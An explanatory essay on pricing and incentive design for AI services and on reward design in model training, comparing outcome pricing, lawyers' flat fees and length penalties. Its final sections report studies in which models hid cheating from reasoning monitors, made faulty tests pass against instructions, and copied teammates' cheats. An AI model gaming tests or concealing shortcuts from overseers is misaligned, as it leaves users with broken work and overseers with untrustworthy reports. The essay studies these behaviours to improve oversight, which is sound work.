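A limit on tokens can save an employer money, but it doesn't show whether the remaining tokens were used well. A buyer who pays for outcomes has less need to know. If an online shop pays 99 cents for each customer request that an AI service resolves, the price is the same whether the service used 500 tokens or 50,000.

Charging per resolved request instead of per token makes a large difference to the provider. If its model starts answering in half as many tokens, the provider collects half as much under a per-token price. Under a price per resolved request, it collects the same amount and keeps what it saves on computing.

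Paying for output can work very well when output is easy to count. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, cites Edward Lazear's research on a company that switched from hourly pay to a piece rate. Productivity rose by 44 percent. About half of the gain came from workers producing more, and the rest came from the new pay attracting more productive workers. But Schwall notes that earlier studies looked at work whose quality was easy to measure. It is much harder to measure how well someone handled a complaint or defended a client in court.

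### Who decides that a request was resolved

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges 99 cents for each successful "outcome" from its AI agent, Fin. Under Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a shopper's request counts as resolved if the shopper confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, Intercom assumes that the answer worked and charges the shop, even if the shopper gave up in frustration.

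Intercom cancels the charge if the shopper later returns to the same conversation for more help. Fin should also pass shoppers to a human when it detects frustration, and the shop pays nothing for that. But a shopper who phones the shop instead, or never buys there again, may still count as satisfied.

The rules also favor guessing. If the shopper doesn't reply, Intercom charges 99 cents when Fin has guessed at an answer but nothing when it has asked a clarifying question. A shop therefore has good reason to watch for confident wrong answers, though this doesn't mean that Intercom encourages Fin to guess.

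Zendesk, a competitor, has stricter rules. It waits 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the AI agent resolved the request. If the model judges that it didn't, the conversation goes into a free "contained" tier, which Zendesk introduced in May 2026. BriefGlance's *Zendesk Bets on AI Workforce with New Pay-for-Resolution Model* puts the starting price at around $1.50 per resolution.

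| What happens after the AI answers | Intercom | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper says nothing more | Charge after 24 hours | Charge after 72 hours if the language model judges the request resolved |
| The shopper asks for a human | No charge | No charge |
| The AI completes a set procedure and hands over to a human as planned | Charge | No charge |

Charging for silence weakens the provider's reason to give good answers. Suppose 100 shoppers contact a shop, and the provider can use either a better model or a cheaper one. (These figures are invented.)

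| | Better model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who get a correct answer | 70 | 55 |
| Shoppers who give up silently | 10 | 25 |
| Shoppers who ask for a human | 20 | 20 |
| Shop pays, if silence counts as success | $79.20 | $79.20 |

The shop pays the same either way, so the provider earns more with the cheaper model, even though 15 fewer shoppers get the help they need. A check like Zendesk's can restore some of the incentive to use the better model. If the check catches four out of five shoppers who gave up and never rejects a correct answer, the provider can charge for 72 requests with the better model and 60 with the cheaper one. At 99 cents each, the better model brings in about 12 cents more per shopper, and the provider will use it if it adds less than that to costs.

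However, the seller runs this check. Zendesk describes the judge as "our LLM" (large language model), and Zendesk earns money from each request it approves. The model is also given only the conversation. If the AI wrongly tells a shopper that the refund period has ended, the shopper may say thank you and leave, and the judge may approve the request. The shop could find such mistakes by checking a sample of conversations against its refund policy, but it may not look hard, since a shopper who gives up on a refund saves the shop money. The shop is the principal here, and the shopper has no say in the contract.

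Buyers were complaining about loose definitions even before Zendesk introduced this pricing in August 2024. That May, in the Zendesk forum thread *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one user reported about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false, against a monthly allowance of 210. The user wanted Zendesk to count only resolutions that a customer had confirmed with a click. That would remove most false resolutions, but the seller would earn nothing for many good answers, because satisfied people often leave without clicking. Under the rules Zendesk later adopted, a click on a suggested help article could count as a resolution in some channels if nobody followed up within 72 hours.

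### Easy requests and changing definitions

Charging one price for every resolved request makes some requests much more profitable than others. Suppose an AI service charges a shop 99 cents per resolved request. A question about opening hours costs the service 5 cents to answer, and it succeeds 90 percent of the time, so it makes an average of 84 cents per question. A disputed payment costs it $1.20 in computing, and it succeeds half the time, so it loses an average of about 70 cents per dispute. The service can avoid that loss by passing disputes straight to a human. If a human costs the shop $8 per dispute, this is wasteful, because spending $1.20 on the AI first would save an average of $4 in human labor.

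Zendesk's new tiers depend on how a conversation ends, not on how hard the request was, although Zendesk presents them as a way to stop buyers from overpaying for simple tasks. Zendesk charges for only one of the three tiers, so a question about opening hours and a payment dispute cost the same if the language model verifies both.

HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, adopted outcome pricing in April 2026. It had charged $1 per conversation and now charges 50 cents per resolved conversation, according to MarTech's *HubSpot moves to outcome-based pricing for some Breeze AI agents* (2026). HubSpot reports that its AI agent resolves 65 percent of conversations. At that rate, it collects an average of 32.5 cents per conversation, about two thirds less than before. HubSpot applies the same idea to a sales tool, but charges $1 for each lead the tool recommends contacting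 rather than for each sale.

Intercom has partly retreated from charging only when Fin resolves a request without human help. In March 2026, it announced in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that it would also charge when Fin completes a procedure the buyer designed to end with a human. Fin was resolving 67 percent of requests on average, and the new definition lets Intercom charge for some of the rest.

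There are good reasons for the change. Some companies want a human to approve every refund, and under the old rule Intercom earned nothing when Fin gathered the details and prepared the refund. A seller that earns money only when no human is involved also has a reason to keep shoppers from reaching one. But paying for completed steps is closer to paying for effort, and the buyer now has to check whether those steps save its staff time.

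### Lawyers who moved from hourly to flat fees

Sellers' prices and resolution rates cannot show how a change in payment affects quality. Better evidence comes from American criminal courts, which must provide a lawyer for any defendant too poor to hire one. In most counties, private lawyers do this work instead of salaried public defenders, according to *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery*.

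In June 2017, six counties in North Carolina stopped paying these lawyers by the hour and began paying a flat fee for each case they closed. The state based the fees on the average hours for each type of case, so expected pay stayed about the same. The fee did not depend on the verdict, because most states forbid that in criminal cases. It rewarded closing a case, which was easy to record, much as Intercom's price rewards ending a conversation.

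In *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense*, Lee (2021) compared these counties with 74 that kept hourly pay, using about 166,000 misdemeanor cases from 2015 to 2019. The study uses difference-in-differences, the method Gong and colleagues applied to the query targets.

| Outcome | Effect of the flat fee |
|---|---|
| Hours the lawyer reported | 11% fewer |
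| Time until the case closed | 25% shorter, or about 27 days |
| Cases that closed on the day lawyer and client first met | up 4.3 percentage points (36%) |
| Defendants convicted | up 4.7 percentage points (11%) |
| Defendants sentenced to jail or prison | up 4.6 percentage points (37%) |

Guilty pleas accounted for the rise in convictions. A plea can be a good result if the lawyer first persuades the prosecutor to reduce the charge, but convictions on the most serious original charge rose by 15 percent.

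Lawyers reported their own hours, so part of that change could reflect different record-keeping. Case closing dates are harder to misreport. Only six counties were on flat fees, so the effects could also be due to chance. Lee repeated the analysis with 1,000 randomly chosen groups of six counties, and few showed effects as large as those in the flat-fee counties.

Unsurprisingly, given how it set the fees, the state did not save money on defense lawyers. Lee estimates that about 211 more people a year went to jail in the six counties because of the change. If each stayed for a month, jailing them would cost local governments about $600,000 a year.

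South Carolina had made a similar change in 2012, when it replaced hourly pay for private defense lawyers with $900 per case. Schwall found that the lawyers then reported 48 percent fewer hours. They also went to court less often, and spent about 30 percent less time there when they did. Yet defendants were no more likely to be found guilty. Their sentences were about three months shorter on average, although that could be due to chance.

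The contrast may be due to how the two states assigned cases. North Carolina's lawyers took cases in strict rotation, so a lawyer who did the minimum would usually still get the next one. Schwall suggests that in South Carolina a lawyer's effort on one case affected the chance of getting more, which may have offset the temptation to do too little. It is also possible that many of the missing hours had done little for clients, or that some lawyers had been padding their bills.

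These changes came before generative AI, but they show why a fall in hours under a fixed fee is hard to interpret. A lawyer who closes a case in four hours instead of ten earns the same fee whether they used a better tool or skipped a meeting with the client.

### Paying for a test of quality

A buyer of AI services could instead pay for quality. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024), by Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, considers a buyer, such as a healthcare company that has an AI summarize medical notes, that cannot tell whether its provider has switched to a cheaper model. The paper proposes that the buyer measure the text's quality and base the payment on the result.

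Suppose the provider has a strong model, which costs 30 cents per summary and passes a quality check 90 percent of the time, and a weak one, which costs 9 cents and passes 60 percent of the time. If the buyer pays w for each summary that passes, the provider will use the strong model if

0.9w − 0.30 ≥ 0.6w − 0.09,

which means that w must be at least 70 cents. The buyer then pays an average of 63 cents per summary, more than twice what the strong model costs to run. A less reliable check makes this worse. If it passed 80 percent of the strong model's summaries and 65 percent of the weak model's, the buyer would have to pay $1.40 for each pass, or $1.12 per summary on average.

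According to *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026), when the buyer can score many summaries, the best contract bases payment on a statistical test. The buyer pays if the scores look more like the strong model's than the weak model's. To design the test, the buyer also needs a good idea of what each model costs and how well it usually scores.

### A second check when the first one warrants it

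Good checks can be expensive. A doctor could compare every summary with the original notes, but the doctor's time might cost more than the summary is worth. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a cheap first check, whose result determines whether the buyer pays for a better one. The contract states in advance which results lead to the second check and what the provider earns in each case.

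The researchers tested this with three OpenAI models and a standard set of 805 prompts. The first check, which costs nothing, was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The second was a human comparison with an answer from another model, GPT-4 Turbo. In the best contract, the buyer pays 3 cents for any long answer without making the comparison. The buyer compares only the short answers and pays 47 cents for each one that beats the GPT-4 Turbo answer. Length was useful because the cheapest model tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one, GPT-4o.

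If each winning answer is worth $2 to the buyer, this contract leads the provider to use GPT-4o, and the buyer gains an average of $1 per prompt. That is 14 percent more than under the best contract without a selective second check. But the calculation assumes that the provider chooses only which model to run. A real provider could also tell the model to keep every answer under 250 characters, so that each one could earn 47 cents.

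In a second test, on software repairs, the best contract depended on the cost of running more tests. When that cost was low, it was best to run them on work that had passed all the first tests. When it was higher, it was better to run them on work that had failed all the first tests, and when it was higher still, not to run them at all.

Checking can also use up everything the buyer stands to gain. If a good answer is worth $2, costs $1 to produce and takes a $1 check to recognize, the buyer gains nothing. Checking at random costs less. In theory, a buyer could reduce their cost almost to zero by checking very rarely and promising an enormous payment when the answer is good. Saig and colleagues consider this impractical, and one of their remedies is a rule that a check can lower the payment but never raise it.

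An adaptive contract requires more information than a single test does. The buyer must know what each of the two checks costs and how each model's answers tend to score on both. Even then, finding the best contract can be computationally intractable when there are many models and the two checks are related.

### Customers who can leave at any time

These contracts assume that both sides know how long the arrangement will last, but customers can usually stop using an AI service whenever they like. Velasevic and colleagues show that this can remove the provider's reason to use the better model.

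If the buyer in the earlier example wants exactly two summaries, the cheapest way to get the provider to use the strong model is to pay only if both pass. A payment of 94 cents is enough, and costs the buyer about 76 cents on average, compared with $1.26 if it pays for each pass separately. But if the contract has no fixed end, and the buyer pays only for a perfect record and leaves after the first failure, the contract ends only when a summary fails. The provider then never earns anything and may as well use the weak model.

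Paying for each success fails with a different kind of customer, one who wants a single bug fixed and stops after the first success. The provider then collects one payment however many attempts it makes. Velasevic and colleagues give the example of two Claude models, one of which succeeded about 1.2 times as often on software repairs but cost 3.4 times as much. Reaching a success with the cheaper model would cost the provider about 64 percent less. This need not be bad for the customer, who still gets a working fix, though after an average of 2 attempts instead of 1.6. The extra attempts matter more if failures do damage or take a long time to check.

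The proposed solution is a running score of how much the results look like the weak model's. The score starts at 1. In the summary example, each pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or 4. When the buyer leaves, the provider receives a fixed sum if the score is 1 or less, and nothing otherwise. A provider with one failure therefore needs at least four passes to be paid.

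The fixed sum has to be large enough for every way in which the buyer might decide to leave. It equals the largest possible value of

extra cost of the strong model ÷ extra chance of payment with the strong model.

If the buyer always leaves after one summary, the extra cost is 21 cents and the extra chance of payment is 30 percentage points. Dividing 21 cents by 0.30 again gives 70 cents. The researchers prove that no contract that works for every way of leaving can have a lower maximum payment.

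A provider that uses the strong model can still earn nothing if its first summary fails and the buyer leaves. The buyer can reduce this risk by accepting a higher score. With a limit of 20, a provider using the strong model would go unpaid at most 5 percent of the time, for the same reason that the token audit described earlier rarely flags an honest provider. But the weak model would also pass more often, so the payment would have to be larger.

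Another version of the contract is for buyers who don't know how each model's scores are distributed. The provider promises an average level of quality, and the test uses only the scores the buyer observes. The buyer still needs some idea of the models' costs and quality to decide how much to pay.

These contracts suit buyers with enough bargaining power to set the terms, such as a large healthcare company, or providers that want to attract customers with a better offer. They depend on scores that reflect what the buyer wants. A medical summary could read well but leave out an allergy, and an AI agent might learn to pass a test without doing the work.

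### Mixed contracts

If no test measures quality well, a weaker incentive may be better than a strong one. In the earlier example, an AI tool cuts a ten-hour contract review to four hours. The law firm charges $500 an hour, each hour costs it $200 and the tool costs $100. The table shows the firm's profit under three contracts, including a mixed one that pays a fixed $4,000 plus $100 an hour.

| Contract | Four hours, with the tool | Ten hours, no tool | Twenty hours, no tool |
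|---|---|---|---|
| $500 an hour | $1,100 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Fixed fee of $5,000 | $4,100 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $4,000 plus $100 an hour | $3,500 | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Under the mixed contract, the firm still gains $500 by using the tool. But it gains only $100 by skipping an hour of work the client needed, compared with $200 under the fixed fee. If the review unexpectedly takes 20 hours, the firm's profit falls by $1,000 instead of $2,000.

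If the hourly part of the payment is above $200, the firm profits from extra hours. At exactly $200, it has no reason to add or skip hours, but also no reason to buy the tool. Below about $183, the tool is worth using. A client who worries about work it cannot check should therefore set the rate only a little below $183. This is similar to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken a bonus when it draws effort away from something the principal cannot measure.

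A cap on hourly pay is simpler but much less effective. The South Carolina Code of Laws still provided for one in 2022, ten years after the switch to flat fees. Its section *Determination of fees for appointed counsel and public defenders* (2022) sets rates of $40 an hour out of court and $60 in court, normally up to $1,000 for a misdemeanor case. A lawyer who works only out of court reaches the cap after 25 hours. Until then, the lawyer can earn more by working slowly, and any further hours are unpaid.

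A cap works better if the firm also shares the savings. Suppose the client caps the contract review at $3,500. The firm makes $1,500 without the tool and $1,100 with it, so the cap alone doesn't make the tool worth using. If the client also pays the firm half the difference between its bill and the cap, the firm collects $2,750 with the tool and makes $1,850, while the client pays $750 less than the cap. The firm can still gain by padding its hours, but each false hour now earns it $250 instead of $500.

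North Carolina chose a different compromise, letting lawyers on the flat fee ask a judge for hourly pay if a case needed an extraordinary amount of time. They received it in about a tenth of cases. This may have helped the clients with the most demanding cases, but Lee found the rise in convictions and jail sentences among the other clients.

A mixed contract is most likely to work better than either a fixed fee or hourly pay when the amount of work is uncertain and the buyer can judge only part of its quality. The saving must also be large enough for both sides to gain. For routine work that the buyer can check easily, a fixed fee gives the agent more reason to use AI and little opportunity to do careless work. If a hidden mistake could send someone to jail, the buyer may reasonably pay by the hour and accept that some hours will be wasted.

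## Rewards for AI agents

When an AI agent resolves a shopper's request, its provider collects the 99 cents and the agent earns nothing. The agent's behavior depends largely on training, in which the developer's software gives each of many attempts at a task a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Reward resembles pay because the developer has to choose something to measure, and training strengthens whatever behavior raises that measure. If the reward counts passed tests, training favors code that passes the tests, whether or not the code does what the customer wanted. The warnings about imperfect measures from Baker and from Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore apply to rewards.

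Much of the rest of the analogy fails. A lawyer can turn down a bad contract, wants extra pay for taking risks and prefers to work fewer hours. A model in training cannot refuse, and the developer can average over thousands of attempts, so it doesn't need to compensate the model for risk. Extra work doesn't lower the model's reward unless the developer adds a penalty for it. A lawyer who moves to a fixed fee can also change their habits the next day, whereas training changes the model itself, so its habits remain when its work is no longer scored.

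### Where long answers come from

Suppose a coding agent writes 6,000 tokens to fix a bug it could have fixed with 2,000. The training reward may have favored long answers. The provider, which charges by the token, may have chosen settings that produce them. Or the customer may have asked for thorough work and allowed a large budget. The customer can rewrite the instructions, and different pricing can change the provider's incentive, but neither undoes what the model learned in training.

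A per-token price affects the model only if the provider acts on it. For example, Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility of a provider training an AI agent to maximize the company's profit. Training can also lengthen answers unintentionally.

For tasks without a definite right answer, developers often show people pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which one they will prefer. The prediction then serves as the reward. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time (an invented figure), the reward model can learn to score answers higher just for being longer, and training will make answers longer without making them better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) treats this as reward hacking, or raising the reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated.

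Length can also creep in through the arithmetic of training. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The strength of the push on each token is

(answer's score − average score) ÷ (spread of the scores × tokens in the answer).

If two of four answers are right and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each wrong answer then gets a penalty of 1, divided by its number of tokens. That is 0.002 per token for a 500-token answer but only 0.0005 for a 2,000-token answer, so wrong answers tend to get longer during training. Among right answers, training favors the short ones.

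This may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training. Many people took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that it may also have come from dividing by length. When they removed both that division and the division by the spread, wrong answers stopped getting progressively longer and the model performed as well as before. They found the same division by length in several popular training programs that predate GRPO. They suspect programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every block of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

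*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this explanation. A model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GRPO, the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly cancel out, so the bias is small. In a related method, GSPO, the bias is stronger and makes answers shorter. A developer would need to test for the bias in each training method instead of assuming that it always adds length.

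Even without these flaws, a reward for correct answers alone gives a model no reason to be brief. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a model that could either write out its reasoning or replace two or three written steps with a single internal one. The model got 77.3 percent of answers right when the reward depended only on accuracy, and 77.1 percent right with about half as much reasoning when the reward also discouraged written steps.

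### Setting a price per token

The obvious correction is to subtract something from the reward for each token. Suppose an AI agent that writes n tokens succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−n/2000).

It succeeds 63 percent of the time after 2,000 tokens and 86 percent after 4,000, so each extra token helps less than the one before. If a success earns 1 and each token costs λ, the average reward is

1 − e^(−n/2000) − λn.

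One more token raises the chance of success by about e^(−n/2000)/2000, and it is worth writing as long as that exceeds λ. The best length is therefore

n = 2000 × ln(1 / (2000λ)),

or zero if λ is 0.0005 or more.

| Cost per token (λ) | Best number of tokens | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 0.00001 | 7,824 | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 3,219 | 80% |
| 0.0004 | 446 | 20% |
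| 0.0005 or more | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows the danger of setting the penalty per token too high. Even the first token raises the chance of success by only about 0.0005, so once the penalty reaches that level, an agent scores highest by writing nothing.

A sensible λ is the cost of a token divided by the value of a success. At $15 per million tokens and $1 per success, λ is 0.000015, and the best length is about 7,000 tokens, with a 97 percent chance of success. A developer who instead picks a round number for λ is in effect guessing what a success is worth. For example, a λ of 0.0001 would be right only if a success were worth 15 cents.

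Developers can limit the number of tokens instead of penalizing each one. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites two such methods, s1, which controls length while the model is in use, and ThinkPrune, which lowers the limit in stages during training. With a limit, using more tokens doesn't reduce the reward until the model reaches the limit. The table compares a limit of 3,219 tokens with a λ of 0.0001 on three tasks. One task keeps the 2,000 in the formula, an easy one replaces it with 500, and a hard one replaces it with 8,000.

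| Task | Price of 0.0001 per token | Limit of 3,219 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,498 tokens, 95% success | 3,219 tokens, 99.8% success |
| Medium | 3,219 tokens, 80% success | 3,219 tokens, 80% success |
| Hard | 1,785 tokens, 20% success | 3,219 tokens, 33% success |

Under the limit, the agent wastes tokens on the easy task, much as a cap on hourly pay does nothing to speed up a lawyer who is still below it. Under the price, the agent's best response is to spend fewer tokens on the hard task than on the medium one and usually fail the hard one, like the thrifty simulated employees who gave up too early on hard software repairs.

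Giving up on a hard task is sometimes the right choice. If every success is worth the same, the tokens may be better used elsewhere. But hard tasks are often worth more. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes penalties that are larger per token on easy questions than on hard ones. In one of them, the penalty is proportional to the share of attempts the model gets right. With eight attempts per question, the penalty per token is an eighth as large on a question the model solves once as on one it always solves. This in effect assumes that a success is worth more when it is rare, which may or may not match what the customer wants.

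### What penalties do to accuracy

Experiments with real models show that a length penalty can help or go wrong. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. In many of the tests, accuracy rose with answer length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. *Selective Latent Thinking* reports a less successful penalty of 0.005 per token. The table shows one result from each paper.

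| Model and test | No penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, competition mathematics | 19.5% correct, over 12,000 tokens | 24.7% correct, about 6,600 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school mathematics | 53.9% correct, 78 tokens | 35.6% correct, 29 tokens |

The Qwen result comes from the best of several penalty strengths and was one of the clearest cases. For Qwen3-1.7B, another of the three models, training without a penalty worked as well as, or slightly better than, training with the best penalty.

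More reasoning could make a model less accurate when it is asked only once. Nohara and colleagues asked each question many times and found that, with longer reasoning, the most common answer was right on more of the questions, but individual answers varied more. In an invented example, a model's most common answer with short reasoning is right on 60 of 100 questions, and it gives that answer in nine out of ten attempts. With long reasoning, its most common answer is right on 70 questions, but it gives that answer in only seven out of ten attempts. Ignoring lucky answers to the other questions, a customer who asks once gets the right answer 54 percent of the time with short reasoning and 49 percent with long. A customer who asks ten times and takes the most common answer would do better with long reasoning, but would pay for ten long answers.

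The Llama model learned what its reward favored, even though it answered fewer questions correctly. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, its average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because using fewer tokens raised the reward by more than the lost correct answers lowered it. A correct answer of 200 tokens would have scored zero, the same as an instant wrong one. *Selective Latent Thinking* includes this experiment, which tested only one penalty strength, to show why its own method is needed, so a smaller penalty might have done much better.

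Some penalties avoid the problem because a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one. Nohara and colleagues tested one that reduces a correct answer's score based on its length relative to other correct answers to the same question. If the reduction is always less than 1, even the longest correct answer scores more than zero.

A penalty on the whole answer still cannot distinguish a step the model needed from one it repeated, an objection *APR* (2026) makes to most such methods. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tries to separate them by estimating how much each step raises the model's probability of reaching the correct answer, then putting most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. This cut reasoning length by an average of 56.3 percent and improved accuracy by 4.3 percent. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*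 reports using over 40 percent fewer tokens on reasoning tasks without a loss of performance.

If a model can answer just as well with half the reasoning, a customer who pays for all of it is probably buying a lot they don't need. The results don't show that this is true of the leading commercial models, whose developers may already have shortened their reasoning. The stepwise method also needs a known correct answer during training, so it is easier to apply to a mathematics problem than to a summary of a patient's history.

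### Penalizing an admission

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a shortcut, such as code that detects a test and returns the expected result. A developer may be tempted to base part of the reward on what the model writes about its work, because penalizing it for describing a shortcut seems like an easy way to discourage shortcuts.

A small training run at Google suggests that putting direct pressure on a model's written reasoning can backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that by the end of the run, words associated with cheating appeared 61 percent less often in the reasoning. But signs of cheating in the solutions had increased by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

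If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and the number had grown by the same 26 percent, unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the training by how often the incriminating words appeared would have thought it very successful.

The run was not part of any model that Google released. In a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence in the first run. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result. Researchers had a monitor read a model's reasoning and made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intent.

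Workers who hide their use of AI usually do so because they expect someone to think less of them. Training can teach an AI agent to hide a shortcut without any such expectation. An attempt that uses the shortcut and admits it scores lower than one that uses it and says nothing, so training makes the admission rarer. An agent that also stopped using the shortcut would fail the test and lose the reward for passing it.

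These experiments examined whether models disclose shortcuts. The models were not asked how long they had worked or which steps they had completed, and what they were told about payment did not vary. The results show that training can suppress an honest admission, but not whether an AI agent would overstate its hours.

### When a cheat is accepted

AI agents can also learn to cheat without further training. Vaid gave them programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required the agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

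Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
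| A cheat reviewed by another AI, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

Some agents cheated without first seeing an example. Among single agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid left out that sentence and gave team agents an empty record, 4 of 68 did. Telling agents what the system would accept seems to have weakened an explicit rule in the same instructions.

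The example also influenced the agents by showing them code that worked. In one comparison, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68 percent still did so when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. The drop shows that acceptance mattered, but if the agents had responded only to approval, one would expect the reversal and penalty to have stopped nearly all of them.

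The timing of honest agents' warnings mattered. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one labeled "accepted". *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar problem in a team of 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grading software, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. A quarter of the agents reported the cheating, but 14 percent cheated despite instructions not to.

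In Vaid's experiments, the habit also carried over to a new problem. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Since the models did not change, a customer may be able to remove most of the effect by starting over with a clean record. That would not work if a developer used the accepted cheats to train the next model.

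Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid warns against using this result to rank companies, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments don't measure how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

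### Rewarding results that someone has checked

Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Code that detects the visible tests would usually fail the hidden ones. The same applies to training, because rewarding a model for passing a faulty test would teach it the cheat that Vaid's agents copied from one another.

Hidden tests can also be wrong, and even good ones cover only part of what a customer wants. If the reward depends only on passing, an honest agent that reports an impossible task scores zero, the same as one that wrote careless code. The developer could reward such reports, but if every report earned 0.3 and a pass earned 1, an agent with less than a 30 percent chance of solving a problem would score more on average by calling it impossible. A report should therefore earn a reward only when someone has confirmed that the task is impossible. Confirming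 this takes time, as do the expensive second checks in contracts for AI services, so it makes most sense for tasks in which a false pass would do real harm.

### Charging for the resources used

The experiments on length support a modest penalty on tokens, provided that the developer bases its size on the value of a success and checks that accuracy on hard tasks doesn't collapse. But if the penalty applies only to written tokens, training favors computation that nobody can read. *Selective Latent Thinking* deliberately trained a model to use such computation, and about two thirds of the model's reasoning steps were internal after training.

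This may be a good trade-off for grade-school mathematics, but it is a worse one when a person needs to follow the reasoning. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* warns against cutting too much in safety-critical work, where people may need the full reasoning to verify the answer. A developer can reduce the problem by charging for computing time, including time spent on internal steps, and by charging less where someone will read the reasoning. The system that runs the model should measure this time, because the AI agent could benefit from misreporting it. If the provider runs that system, the customer still has to trust the provider's count.

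### Leaving reports of effort out of the reward

A model's written reasoning clearly gives information about what the model did, but the reward in Google's training run made it less informative. The reasoning mentioned 89 percent of the shortcuts at the start of the run and 64 percent by the end. This is a good reason to read the reasoning without scoring it, although Holmström's analysis seems to support using a model's reports in the reward, since a contract should use any signal that gives further information about what the agent did.

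If a reward model gives a higher score to an AI agent that describes ten careful checks, training will favor describing such checks, whether or not the agent made them. If it gives a lower score because the work sounds too easy, training will favor reports that don't mention the tool that made it easy. How hard the work sounds should not change the score for the finished work.

Ignoring reports altogether would let false ones go uncorrected, but some claims are easy to check. If an AI agent says it ran all the tests, the developer can compare this with the log of commands it sent. The developer can then base the reward on whether the statement matches the log rather than on how much work it describes. This is much harder when the claimed work leaves no trace, such as considering an alternative and rejecting it.

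It is also unclear how a developer should respond to an admission. Marking down only the attempts whose reasoning included an admission would penalize honesty again. The developer could instead use the admission to find and fix the flaw in the test, then rescore every attempt, including those without an admission. Even that may not be enough. Vaid cites a 2026 study in which models learned to conceal cheating when only their final actions were penalized, and they also concealed it on tasks they had not seen in training.
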